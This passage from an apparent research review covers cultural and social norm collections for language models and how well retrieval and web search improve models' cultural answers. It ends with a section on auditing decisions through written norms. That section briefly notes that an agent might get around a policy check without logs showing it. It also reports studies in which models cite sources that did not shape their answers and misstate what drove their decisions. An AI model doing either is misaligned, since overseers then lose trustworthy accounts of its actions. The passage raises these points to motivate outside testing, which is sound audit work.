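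The smaller number of ratings from non-native speakers of English can't explain the gap between them and native speakers, because it should have lowered their correlation only to about 0.73, and the correlation was 0.62. Some non-native speakers may have missed a nuance in the English wording, but the gap is still the best evidence in the study that the labels match some people's views better than others'.

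In the last two columns, GPT-4's correlation is within 0.11 of Social Chemistry's in every region, and both are lowest for Latin America and for African and Islamic countries. Part of that similarity comes from comparing both with the same noisy averages, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Still, the results give little reason to expect that adding Social Chemistry to GPT-4 would have improved its match with the people it matched worst.

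A high correlation also doesn't show that a collection covers a group's own norms, because the volunteers rated only situations already in it. Someone in Seoul can agree with an American label about skipping a friend's wedding, while the collection has no rule about how to pour a drink for an older colleague.

### Collections with a wider reach

Two newer collections try to cover many countries. CultureAtlas, which is unrelated to the Australian Cultural Atlas website, comes from Wikipedia. According to *Massively Multi-Cultural Knowledge Acquisition & LM Benchmarking* (2024), its builders searched for pages on topics such as dining etiquette, dating and education in each country, and also covered regions within countries and ethnic and language groups. CultureBank has about 23,000 entries based on TikTok comments and Reddit posts.

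Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, found that about 19% of CultureAtlas entries and 25% of CultureBank entries concern the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. CultureAtlas spans about 150 countries. If the rest of its entries were divided equally among the other countries, each would have about one entry for every 35 about the United States. Many countries presumably have even fewer, since CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia, which doesn't cover countries equally.

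CultureBank's sources leave another gap in coverage. For the TikTok half of *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 720,000 English comments on videos tagged as being about cultural differences or culture shock. These comments are a good source for customs that surprise travelers and migrants, such as not tipping in Japan, but a poor one for customs that no English-speaking visitor has noticed. A model trained on English text is also least likely to have learned those unnoticed customs.

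Shi and colleagues' tests of models are consistent with this. They grouped 1,169 entries by the number of comments behind each one and scored how well a model's advice reflected the custom. GPT-4 scored 76 out of 100 on entries with more than 50 comments and 65 on entries with 20 or fewer, which made up about four-fifths of the set. The entries with few comments, where the model did worst, could still be worth having, but they are also more likely to be wrong because they rest on less evidence.

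### Where the models fall short

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* uses the 100 Social Chemistry workers to compare models with groups inside the United States. In August 2024, the researchers asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of the 400 rules. Fifty workers had already answered that question for each rule. With the five bands numbered 0 to 4, the distance between a model and a group on one rule is

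|the group's most common answer − the model's answer|

and the researchers averaged this distance over all the rules. Nine of the models came closest to workers aged 18 to 29 and the other two to workers in their thirties. Eight came closest to people who earned $75,000 to $100,000. All 11 came closest to people who had never married and had no children.

The paper concludes that models favor younger, wealthier adults. Its evidence is fairly consistent on age but mixed on income, because the other three models, including GPT-4o, came closest to people earning under $30,000. The $75,000–100,000 group also had only 15 members, about half of whom rated any given rule. The results on marriage and children may partly reflect group size, since unmarried and childless workers were the majority and a large group's most common answer is more stable. The ranking also doesn't show how much closer the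 best-matched group was than the next.

More recent work looks at differences between countries. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 requests for each norm in NormAd, the collection of etiquette stories from 75 countries. Only some requests named the country. A language model judged whether the answers broke the norm or encouraged the user to break it.

For norms about how people treat each other, Gemini 2 Flash did so in 22% of answers when the request left out the country and 16% when it named one. GPT-4o's rate was 15% either way, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 4% to 7% when the request named a country. All three models had lower rates for Western countries such as the United States, Britain, Sweden and New Zealand than for China and South Korea. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because no human experts checked the judge's verdicts.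 All three models are also now old. The direction of the results is consistent with Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's finding that models understate how much norms differ between societies.

These results are compatible with the high correlation between GPT-4 and people from Confucian countries, because Santy and colleagues asked those people about situations from an American collection, while Cheng and colleagues tested models on Chinese and Korean etiquette. A model can agree with Korean volunteers about American situations and still give bad advice about etiquette in Korea.

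*CultureForest* has 312 questions about New Zealand and 74 about China, so an overall score on it can hide such gaps.

### One entry per country

Even an accurate national entry can mislead. Suppose half of a country's hosts live in cities and half in the countryside, and that 30% of city hosts and 90% of rural hosts expect a guest to finish everything on the plate. Nationally, 60% expect it, so the entry reads "Finish your plate", but a visitor who follows it in a city does what only 30% of hosts there expect. Any entry that records only the national majority view can fail in this way where local views differ.

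Borah and colleagues measured disagreement of this kind with PACT, a set of scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a guest in Japan would rather not take off their shoes at the host's home. The researchers collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios from 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants said both what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular of two options.

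People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes a norm seem more negotiable, while outsiders have a simpler picture of it. For example, a Brazilian knows which Brazilian hosts care about a rule, but may assume that everyone in Japan feels the same way about removing shoes indoors.

If that explanation is right, agreement among outsiders is poor evidence that an entry is accurate. Workers in the United States wrote all of NormBank's entries, including those about Cambodian New Year. They might well agree on a Cambodian custom that Cambodians would argue about. Someone building a knowledge base who used agreement as a quality check would then keep the outsiders' simple version and discard the Cambodians' more realistic one.

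Borah and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which scenarios divide people. They used six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and often asked a model to answer as a person of a particular country, age and gender. The models frequently picked the majority's option, but the variation in a model's answers had a correlation of at most 0.24 with the variation in people's answers. These personas didn't consistently bring the models' answers closer to people's. Dillion and colleagues captured the spread of human judgments better by changing the prompt, so the weakness may depend on the method and model size.

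The models also treated norms as more binding in some countries than in others. Llama-3.1-8B most often put personal preference first in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. It most often put the norm first in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. This may partly reflect real differences in how strictly people enforce norms, but the scenarios can't separate those differences from stereotypes in the training text. Adding one firm rule about Bangladesh to the prompt could strengthen such a stereotype, because the rule wouldn't show that Bangladeshis disagree about it.

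CultureBank's format avoids some of this. Its entries can describe groups such as Californians, Asian Americans or international students, and each has an agreement level, the share of the underlying comments that support it. One entry records that some people in South Africa find it frustrating to calculate prices and taxes separately and that others do not. But an entry may be based on as few as five comments. If three of five support a custom, the agreement level is 60%. The commenters are not a random sample, but even if they were, that figure would have a standard error of about 22 points.

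### Twenty years of change

A collection can also go out of date. The best evidence on how fast comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviors were in 10 situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. A survey from 2000–2003 had asked about 12 of the behaviors in the same situations. The researchers could compare the two surveys in 26 societies, and their main analysis of change used 22.

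Overall, norms had become more permissive by 0.03 points, which is almost nothing. Individual behaviors changed more, and in both directions.

| Behavior | Average change | Societies where ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
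| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The other four behaviors (kissing, talking, singing and bargaining) changed by less than 0.1. Ratings for all 12 moved up or down by an average of about 0.2 points. Forbes and colleagues collected Social Chemistry between November 2019 and May 2020, so its entries are six to seven years old. If norms change at a steady rate, a typical rating would have moved by about 0.06 points since then, and the rating for crying by about 0.17. Neither change is enough to turn "bad" into "okay". For ordinary behavior in public places, one worker's unusual judgment is a much bigger source of error than the age of the entry.

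That estimate rests on two surveys, which can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. The participants were mostly young, and more than half were students. The comparison also leaves out behavior that was not in the older survey, such as mobile phone use, which the researchers added in 2023. Old collections are probably weakest on norms about new technology, because they will have no entries for them. Rules from 2020, for example, won't cover whether it is rude to let an AI system take notes in a meeting.

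The survey also suggests that collections that favor American norms can be useful elsewhere. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, and people around the world largely agreed on which behavior suits which place. A rule against shouting in a library should be useful in Dhaka as well as Chicago. But the researchers chose behaviors that exist nearly everywhere, so the result doesn't extend to customs that only some societies have, such as how an Afghan man greets his cousin at an engagement party.

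Societies also mostly agreed on why people object to a behavior, such as because it is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, and differed mainly in how much weight they gave each concern. An entry that records the reason for a norm might therefore be more useful in other societies than one that records only a verdict. Social Chemistry's moral foundation labels come close to recording reasons, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make entries more useful across societies.

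### Norms that belong to one group

Some norms hold only in a particular office, family or group chat, and a general collection is harmful if its rule contradicts the local one. For LoSoNA, Winiarek and colleagues wrote chats based on 22 such norms. In some groups, members never apologize for an obvious mistake. In others, they answer yes-or-no questions with a single word, or greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. A retrieved rule such as "You should comfort a friend who has had bad news" would lead a newcomer to break the sarcastic group's norm.

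Each model had to infer the norm from two or three examples in a conversation of about 27 messages. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models followed the norm in 21% to 47% of the 38 chats. Hinting that a norm might be present made a difference on average, but asking the models to fit in with the group's tone and habits did not. The scores are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues had discarded chats in which a Gemini model's usual reply already followed the norm. The judge was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 100 replies, it passed 29%, while a human reviewer passed 38%.

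Li and colleagues' NormGym makes inference harder still by using arbitrary norms. The table shows how often the model finished the task without breaking the norm. The last two columns show results for GPT-5.6 Sol when it was given the norm in writing, and for people who had to work it out.

| Type of norm | Claude Opus 5, inferring | GPT-5.6 Sol, inferring | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | People, inferring (best result) |
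|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where one may go | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| How or when one may move | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| How to queue | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Who gets a seat or door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate by 47 points, and by 71 points for queues. This is among the largest gains from a written norm in any recent test. The human figures come from 50 people and cover 25 of the 50 norms. They count only the best performance on each norm, so an average person would do worse.

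The models learned little from others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping a certain distance from members of another group as a rule. It then observed others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized for a move of its own. Most people, by contrast, reported learning mainly from what others did, or from both that and their own mistakes.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, and its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%. A model this small is a weak test of what training could achieve, but writing the norm down takes far less work anyway.

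But someone has to know a norm before they can write it down, and a group's members may never have put it into words. James's employer can easily record its ban on hot food at desks, but is less likely to record that his team never apologizes in the group chat. By the time someone writes that down, the team may have changed.

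## Cultural knowledge bases tested against web search and unaided models

National customs are easier to write down than the habits of one team, and several projects have collected them for many countries. A developer who wants a model to give better advice about Ethiopia or Korea could have it search one of these collections or the web. The main experiment comparing the two used small models from around 2024. For the one model that could use web search, it improved multiple-choice answers more than the collection did, but it also led to more stereotyped answers.

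### Where the collections come from

CANDLE contains statements about cultures that software extracted from web text on a large scale. CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia, and CultureBank on TikTok and Reddit. A language model wrote the statements in Mango. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, object that such collections mostly hold short, isolated facts, while many traditions are sequences, like the steps from proposal to marriage in Indonesia.

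A collection's source also limits how much it can add to what a model has learned. Wikipedia and ordinary web pages make up much of what language models train on, so a model may already have learned a good part of CANDLE and CultureAtlas. Mango can't contain a custom that its source model never learned, but it may contain many that a smaller model lacks.

### One large knowledge base against the web

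Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues merged four sources into a knowledge base of about 468,000 short texts. Just over half are CultureAtlas summaries of Wikipedia articles, and 42% come from Cube, a list of landmarks, art and dishes from eight countries. CultureBank supplies 5%, and SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes, supplies 1.5%.

The knowledge base's size is misleading because only the CultureBank texts, about one in twenty, consistently describe what people do in particular situations. One CultureAtlas summary, for example, is about a satirical German political party. Only one of Cube's eight countries, the United States, is among the ten in the experiment's main test.

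For each question, a program retrieved the five most similar texts. The non-selective version put all five into the prompt, while the selective version included only those the model first judged relevant. The researchers tried both versions on Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. They could test web search only on Gemini, through a Google service that turns the prompt into a search query and adds text from the resulting pages.

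The researchers used two tests of cultural knowledge. The first was about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from BLEnD about everyday life, such as which drink people usually offer at weddings in a given country. Most BLEnD questions are about what people do, so they are closer to descriptive norms than to injunctive ones. The second test was NormAd's etiquette stories, with either the country alone or the country and a relevant value in the prompt. The table shows which method worked best for each model.

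| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Web search | Knowledge base, non-selective | Knowledge base, selective, level with no help |
| NormAd, country | Web search | Knowledge base, selective | Knowledge base, selective |
| NormAd, country and value | Web search | No help | Knowledge base, selective, level with no help |

With the three models' results pooled, the best version of the knowledge base scored 80.5% on BLEnD, which was not significantly better than no help (p = 0.09). A test with this many questions can detect very small differences, so the average gain was probably well under a percentage point. On NormAd, selective retrieval did significantly better than no help in the pooled results. When the prompt included a value, that gain must have come from Gemini, since GPT-4o mini did best unaided and OLMo's score hardly changed.

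The relevance check was useful because retrieved texts often matched only part of a story, such as the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Even a text that matches both can mislead. One CultureBank entry describes British people as especially fond of tropical fruit. A BLEnD question asks for the most popular fruit in Britain and offers apple, durian, mango and orange. A model that relied on the CultureBank entry would probably choose mango, but apple is more likely to be correct.

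### Ethiopia's most popular team

Another BLEnD question asks for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. The options are "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". Unaided, Gemini chose Real Madrid, probably because the name appears so often in text about popular teams. With web search, it chose the right answer, "coffee", which is short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

Some versions of the knowledge base also led to the right answer, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. The only text that passed the relevance check was about Ethiopian sport in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that it steered the model away from answers from other countries. This is plausible because the other three teams come from South Korea, Iran and Spain. A model that has learned where they play can find the answer by elimination. So a knowledge base can lead to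 a correct answer without containing it, as the earlier tests with irrelevant triples also showed.

On all the questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% unaided, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with web search. The knowledge base raised the score by less than a fifth as much as web search did.

In this comparison, web search replaced both the knowledge base and the method of searching it. Google's search engine is much better than a basic embedding search, and the researchers attribute the knowledge base's results to its retriever as well as to gaps in its content. Running the same search program over both sources would separate the two effects. Web search may also have had an unfair advantage on NormAd, because it could return the Cultural Atlas page a question was based on.

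### Stereotypes and stories

The third test used about 4,600 items to check whether the models would guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. A typical item describes someone as "a fighter" and offers Albanian, Afghan, Filipino, Guyanese and a question mark for "unsure", which is the only answer counted as correct. Gemini did best unaided, and far better than the other two models. Web search made it choose the stereotyped nationality much more often.

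The researchers' explanation is that web pages can present stereotypes as facts. The knowledge base also contained stereotypes, including the collection the test was based on, but it harmed Gemini's answers much less. One version of it slightly reduced stereotyping across the three models. Its entries begin with the words "One stereotype of", which may have led the models to treat them as stereotypes rather than facts. If so, a label on an entry can matter as much as its content, and web pages rarely carry such labels. Alternatively, search results in the prompt may simply make a model more likely to answer, which this test always penalizes.

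Finally, the researchers had Gemini write short stories set in each of the ten countries, for example about a guest who arrives at a dinner party at an acceptable time. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories about their own country were, from 0 to 4, without knowing how the model had produced them. Stories written unaided, with the selective knowledge base and with web search got similar ratings, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.83) and no sign that the best method depended on the country (p = 0.65).

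With 90 raters and 30 stories each, the study had a 99.8% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect, so the result is good evidence that neither source helped much with these stories. However, with web search, Gemini sometimes summarized information about the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down. Some of the stories it did write had more local detail. For a Mexican family meal, both sources led to specific dishes and games that the unaided version lacked. The raters' scores suggest that such details don't by themselves make a story read as if a local had written it.

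### Extracting a graph from GPT-4o

Tonga and colleagues took a different approach and built the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph from GPT-4o's own output. It covers China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Like ATOMIC, it consists of if-then statements, but it links them into chains:

A<sub>0</sub> –R<sub>1</sub>→ A<sub>1</sub> –R<sub>2</sub>→ A<sub>2</sub> … –R<sub>k</sub>→ A<sub>k</sub>

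Each A is an action and each R is one of five relations, such as what a person needs to do first or what others will want to do next. In an invented chain about a wedding, a man's family visits a woman's parents, the parents accept the proposal, and both families choose a date.

1. **Start.** GPT-4o writes if-then statements for each of 65 subtopics, such as breakfast, wedding clothes or inheritance.
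2. **Fill in.** For statements about what someone will want to do next, it writes the steps between the two actions.
3. **Extend.** It then writes what might follow the last action. If a new action closely resembles an existing one, the program uses the existing one.
4. **Repeat.** The program runs the second and third steps three times, and carries at most six continuations per action into the next round.

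The researchers did this in English for all five countries and also in the local language for four of them. After cleaning, they had about 37,000 statements in English and 17,000 in the local languages. Two native speakers per country then judged samples. The table shows how often they said yes, first for the English version and then for the local-language one.

| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
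|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8% / 59.1% | 86.9% / 85.2% | 70.2% / 59.9% |
| Egypt | 56.9% / 13.4% | 89.2% / 82.8% | 96.1% / 89.9% |
| England | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| Indonesia | 40.0% / 42.1% | 81.0% / 70.7% | 72.2% / 73.9% |
| Japan | 72.7% / 55.9% | 88.3% / 83.4% | 42.9% / 63.9% |

English did better on most measures, which Tonga and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge best in English. For Japan, however, the English chains were less coherent than the Japanese ones, perhaps because they averaged 18 steps instead of four and so had more room for mistakes. Length can't fully explain this, because Egypt's English chains were nearly as long and almost all of them passed.

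The "correct" column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because raters judged whether both actions were valid and whether the relation between them made sense. A statement can meet both criteria even if few people in the country behave that way. Many statements were also not specific to the country. In the Arabic version for Egypt, raters considered only about one in eight culturally specific.

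### Small gains on questions, larger ones on stories

Tonga and colleagues added the graph's statements to the prompts of 12 small models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered three-option questions from IndoCulture, which covers 11 Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture, which covers 13 Arab countries. A program retrieved either the five most relevant statements or one chain. For comparison, the researchers also tried five statements from Mango. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

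| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture, English prompt | IndoCulture, Indonesian prompt | ArabCulture, English prompt | ArabCulture, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango statements | +0.6 | +1.0 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Graph statements in English | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Graph chains in English | +0.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Graph statements in the local language | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
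| Graph chains in the local language | +1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The gains on IndoCulture are small but fairly consistent. The ArabCulture averages combine much larger gains and losses. With an English prompt and Arabic statements, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 57.3% to 42.9% and instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. Six of the 12 models scored below 35% unaided, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and stayed near that level.

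Such large changes probably have little to do with Arab customs. When the prompt was in Arabic too, the same statements lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.9% to 37.5%, so a gain of 10 points became a loss of 10. If the model had learned something useful from the statements, its score should not depend so heavily on the language of the question. The graph is also a poor match for ArabCulture because it covers only one of the 13 countries, Egypt.

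Stories improved more. Three instruction-tuned models wrote stories in English about China, Egypt and Indonesia, and two people per country rated them from 1 to 10. On average, one chain from the graph raised the rating for cultural relevance from 6.7 to 7.9, while five Mango statements raised it only to 7.0. The gain was largest for Egypt, at nearly two points. Results varied for stories in the local languages. Llama's Indonesian stories gained 1.6 points for cultural relevance, but its Arabic stories about Egypt gained nothing.

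These ratings seem to contradict the ten-country study, in which neither source helped. One likely reason is that Tonga and colleagues drew their 25 story topics from the 65 subtopics for which GPT-4o had written chains, so the graph always had something suitable. A chain of ten or more steps is also closer to a ready-made plot than five separate facts are, which could explain part of its lead over Mango. With only two raters per country, one person's taste can also affect the average considerably.

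### Why a model's own graph may not help it

A graph can help a weaker model by supplying what a stronger one has learned. In an invented example, GPT-4o has learned 80 of 100 customs and a small model has learned 50, including 45 of GPT-4o's 80. A complete and accurate record of what GPT-4o has learned would add 35 customs and bring the small model's total to 85, but it would add nothing for GPT-4o. A later model that had already learned 95 of the 100 could gain at most five from this record.

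Tonga and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. They report that smaller and base models benefited most, while larger instruction-tuned models had modest or mixed results. They did not give GPT-4o its own graph.

GPT-4o might still benefit from its graph as a reminder, as a small model in the NormCraft experiments benefited from writing out norms for itself. But GPT-4o could also write norms when it needs them, so a stored graph would be worth having only if it worked better than norms it wrote itself.

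Human correction can make a stored collection better than its source. Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, had GPT-3.5 describe the norms in about 23,000 Chinese conversations. Annotators familiar with the culture sorted those descriptions into 35 general norms, such as respect for authority, and marked good and bad examples of each. The 35 norms covered 64% of the descriptions. Adding the resulting norm data improved other models' detection of emotions, sentiment and the purpose of each remark. The annotators contributed their own judgments, but they could only sort and correct norms that GPT-3.5 had proposed.

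### When the answer is in the collection

As with the fact graphs, retrieval helps most with cultural questions when the collection contains the answer. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested retrieval on questions about Latin American music, food, film and other cultural topics. Each question came from one of 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles, which also made up the collection. Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.2% unaided and 93.4% with retrieved passages.

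Turning the articles into a graph lost much of this benefit. With retrieved triples in the prompt, the model scored 75.6%, gaining less than half as much as it did from ordinary text. A system that also trained a network to summarize the relevant part of the graph for the model reached 89.7%. It learned from other questions in the same set, so some of its gain may reflect practice at the task. The graph did make prompts shorter, at about 875 tokens compared with 2,814 for the passages.

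In *CORAL*, Lee, Song and Kang (2026) searched Wikipedia in 13 languages to answer questions that, like real users' questions, were not written from its articles. Ordinary retrieval raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on BLEnD from 62.1% to at most 64.3%, and on CLIcK, a set of questions about Korean culture, from 48.1% to at most 56.1%.

They raised the scores to 67.8% and 58.9% by adding a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which chose the languages to search, discarded weak passages and rewrote the query if the evidence was insufficient. Some of that gain may come from the large model's own cultural knowledge, since it can add local terms the user never mentioned to the query. A developer with access to Qwen3-235B could also ask it the question directly.

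### Retrieving people instead of norms

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieved people's views from the World Values Survey, which asked 97,221 respondents about topics such as trust, religion and politics. A language model condensed each person's answers into a short summary of their values. To predict how someone in a different survey had answered a question, the system looked for World Values Survey respondents with a similar background and put the three best matches in the prompt.

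One case concerns a 63-year-old married Presbyterian man in the United States and the question of whether premarital sex is wrong. The search found three White American men aged 60 to 65, including a divorced graduate with progressive politics and a married moderate, so the model had evidence that men like him disagree.

The researchers reduced every answer to one side of a scale or the other and averaged accuracy over six regional surveys.

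| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| The person's background | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Background and similar people's values | 62.0% | 59.8% |

The first row is an unfair baseline because the model had no information about the person it was meant to imitate. Compared with the second row, retrieval added 4.3 and 3.2 points. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that data from people can improve a model's estimates. Retrieving more people didn't help, and with ten summaries GPT-4o mini fell back to 60.7%.

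Values also differ from norms. A man who sees nothing wrong with premarital sex may still know that his church disapproves of it. A system like this could help predict how opinions divide within a country, but it wouldn't help a visitor know how to behave at dinner.

### Newer models with web search

Few studies test cultural retrieval on large recent models, and those that do use web search. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages about practical situations, such as choosing flowers in late August, when a Chinese festival affects what they symbolize. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 37.9% to 44.5%. Most of the benefit was on difficult questions. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to 18.5% on the hardest group but only from 90.9% to 92.6% on the easiest.

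Other models gained little or nothing from web search. Qwen-Max went from 19.0% to 19.3%, and Qwen3-235B fell from 23.7% to 22.5%. Lin and colleagues suspect the Qwen models had too little training in using search results. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only without search.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,064 factual questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages. The best unaided model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly, followed by GPT-5.5 at 55.1%. Web search added 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, which stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 39.0% in the main test, so the search test evidently used different questions or scoring, and only the changes are informative. In *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), which uses questions about videos, search raised GPT-5's score from 42.2 to 44.8. The main difficulty was recognizing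 what was on screen, and text search can't help much with that.

A system that searches only when the model is unsure could save time, but it would miss many of the model's mistakes. On *MSQA*, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

None of these experiments gave a leading model CultureBank, Mango or another cultural collection. The closest evidence is that leading models improved in *CultureForest* when the prompt included the right norms, while Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing from retrieved NormBank entries in *NormAct*. A good cultural collection could therefore still help a current model if it contained the right entry and the search found it.

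Such a collection would probably need to include languages other than English. Chen and colleagues looked for direct English evidence for the answers to their 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. Most existing cultural knowledge bases are in English, so they probably lack most of these answers.

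## Inspecting and correcting decisions through written norms

A norm knowledge base could make a model's answers easier to check even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Suppose James's assistant refuses to have a curry delivered to his desk and cites his employer's rule, "No hot food at desks". James can look up the rule and dispute it, which he couldn't do with an unexplained refusal. But if the rule didn't affect the refusal, getting it changed won't help him.

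### Four parts of auditability

Auditability includes several abilities, and a system can offer some without the others:

- **Reading:** James can see which norms were in the assistant's prompt.
- **Tracing:** he can connect this refusal to one entry, and that entry to its source.
- **Correcting:** someone can change the entry, and later decisions change with it.
- **Contesting:** James, or the colleague who sits next to him, can object to someone with the authority to change the rule.

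A plain list of rules provides only the first. With Social Chemistry 101, for example, a reader can find the Reddit post or advice column behind a rule but can't tell what kind of person wrote it.

Tracing also depends on what the system records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider agents, which are models that take actions such as sending emails or making payments. They describe the result of a complete audit as

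V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with the policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is how well the record is protected against tampering. Any of these can be missing. A log might show that an agent sent a customer an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent was getting around the check.

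A missing field can also make it impossible to tell whether an action complied with a norm. If the log of James's orders lists the dish and the time but not where he planned to eat, nobody can check the orders against the rule "No hot food at desks". An employer that writes down a norm therefore also has to record the facts that the norm depends on. Recording them is easy for the hot food rule and much harder for "You should be respectful of others at work". Nian and colleagues limit this part of their analysis to rules that a program can check.

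### Citations that had no effect

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven failed this standard because the model had answered first and then attached a passage that looked suitable. Further training that rewarded correct answers didn't help in the three search agents they tested, and one did slightly worse than the original model.

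The rate of unfaithful citations for norms could be higher or lower. Models may cite less faithfully where they have already learned the answer, as with most everyday American norms, and more faithfully for the rules of James's office. If one in seven citations were unfaithful, a reader couldn't tell which ones, even if every answer was correct.

Asking the model what mattered isn't a reliable alternative. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests whether a model can propose a change to the input that would reverse its answer. The researchers submitted the changed inputs in new conversations and found the models' proposals unreliable. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares the importance a model reports for each factor with what happens when that factor changes. Some of its prompts instruct the model to rate every factor as highly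 important even if it isn't, which shows why a stated rating needs an outside check.

### Testing a norm by changing it

The outside check is to change the norm and see whether the decision changes:

1. Save the full prompt, including every retrieved entry, and the version of the model.
2. Run the prompt several times without changes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
3. Delete the cited norm, negate it, or swap it for another, and run each version in a new conversation.
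4. As a control, make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the norm.
5. Compare how often the model makes the same decision.

The effect of the norm is then

effect = P(decision | original norm) − P(decision | changed norm)

In the invented results below, James's assistant receives his order 20 times with each version of the rule.

| Rule in the prompt | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
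| Original: "No hot food at desks" | 19 |
| Reworded: "Employees may not eat hot meals at their desks" | 19 |
| Deleted | 12 |
| Swapped: "Visitors must sign in at reception" | 12 |
| Negated: "Hot food is allowed at desks" | 3 |

Deleting the rule lowers the refusal rate by 35 points, from 95% to 60% (95% interval roughly 12 to 58 points), and negating it lowers the rate by 80 points. The rule influences the assistant, but the assistant would often refuse without it, perhaps because it has learned that strong smells annoy people. Deletion alone can therefore make a norm look less influential than it is. If the assistant had still refused 19 times with the negated rule, the rule it cited would not have affected its decisions, and the employer couldn't have changed its behavior by editing the rule.

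The test measures how often a norm matters, but it can't show whether the norm caused a particular refusal. James's order might have been among the 60% that the assistant would have refused anyway. Deleting a norm can also appear to have no effect if another retrieved entry contains the same rule. In that case, the tester has to remove both. An uncited norm may have been the real influence, so a thorough test changes uncited norms too.

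*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies a swap test to legal reasoning. A model reads the facts of a human rights case and decides whether they violate Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether they violate Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The facts might violate both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the article. The researchers therefore rely mainly on cases where the correct verdicts differ. Swap tests on norms need the same care, because replacing the ban on hot food with a ban on strong smells shouldn't change the verdict on curry.

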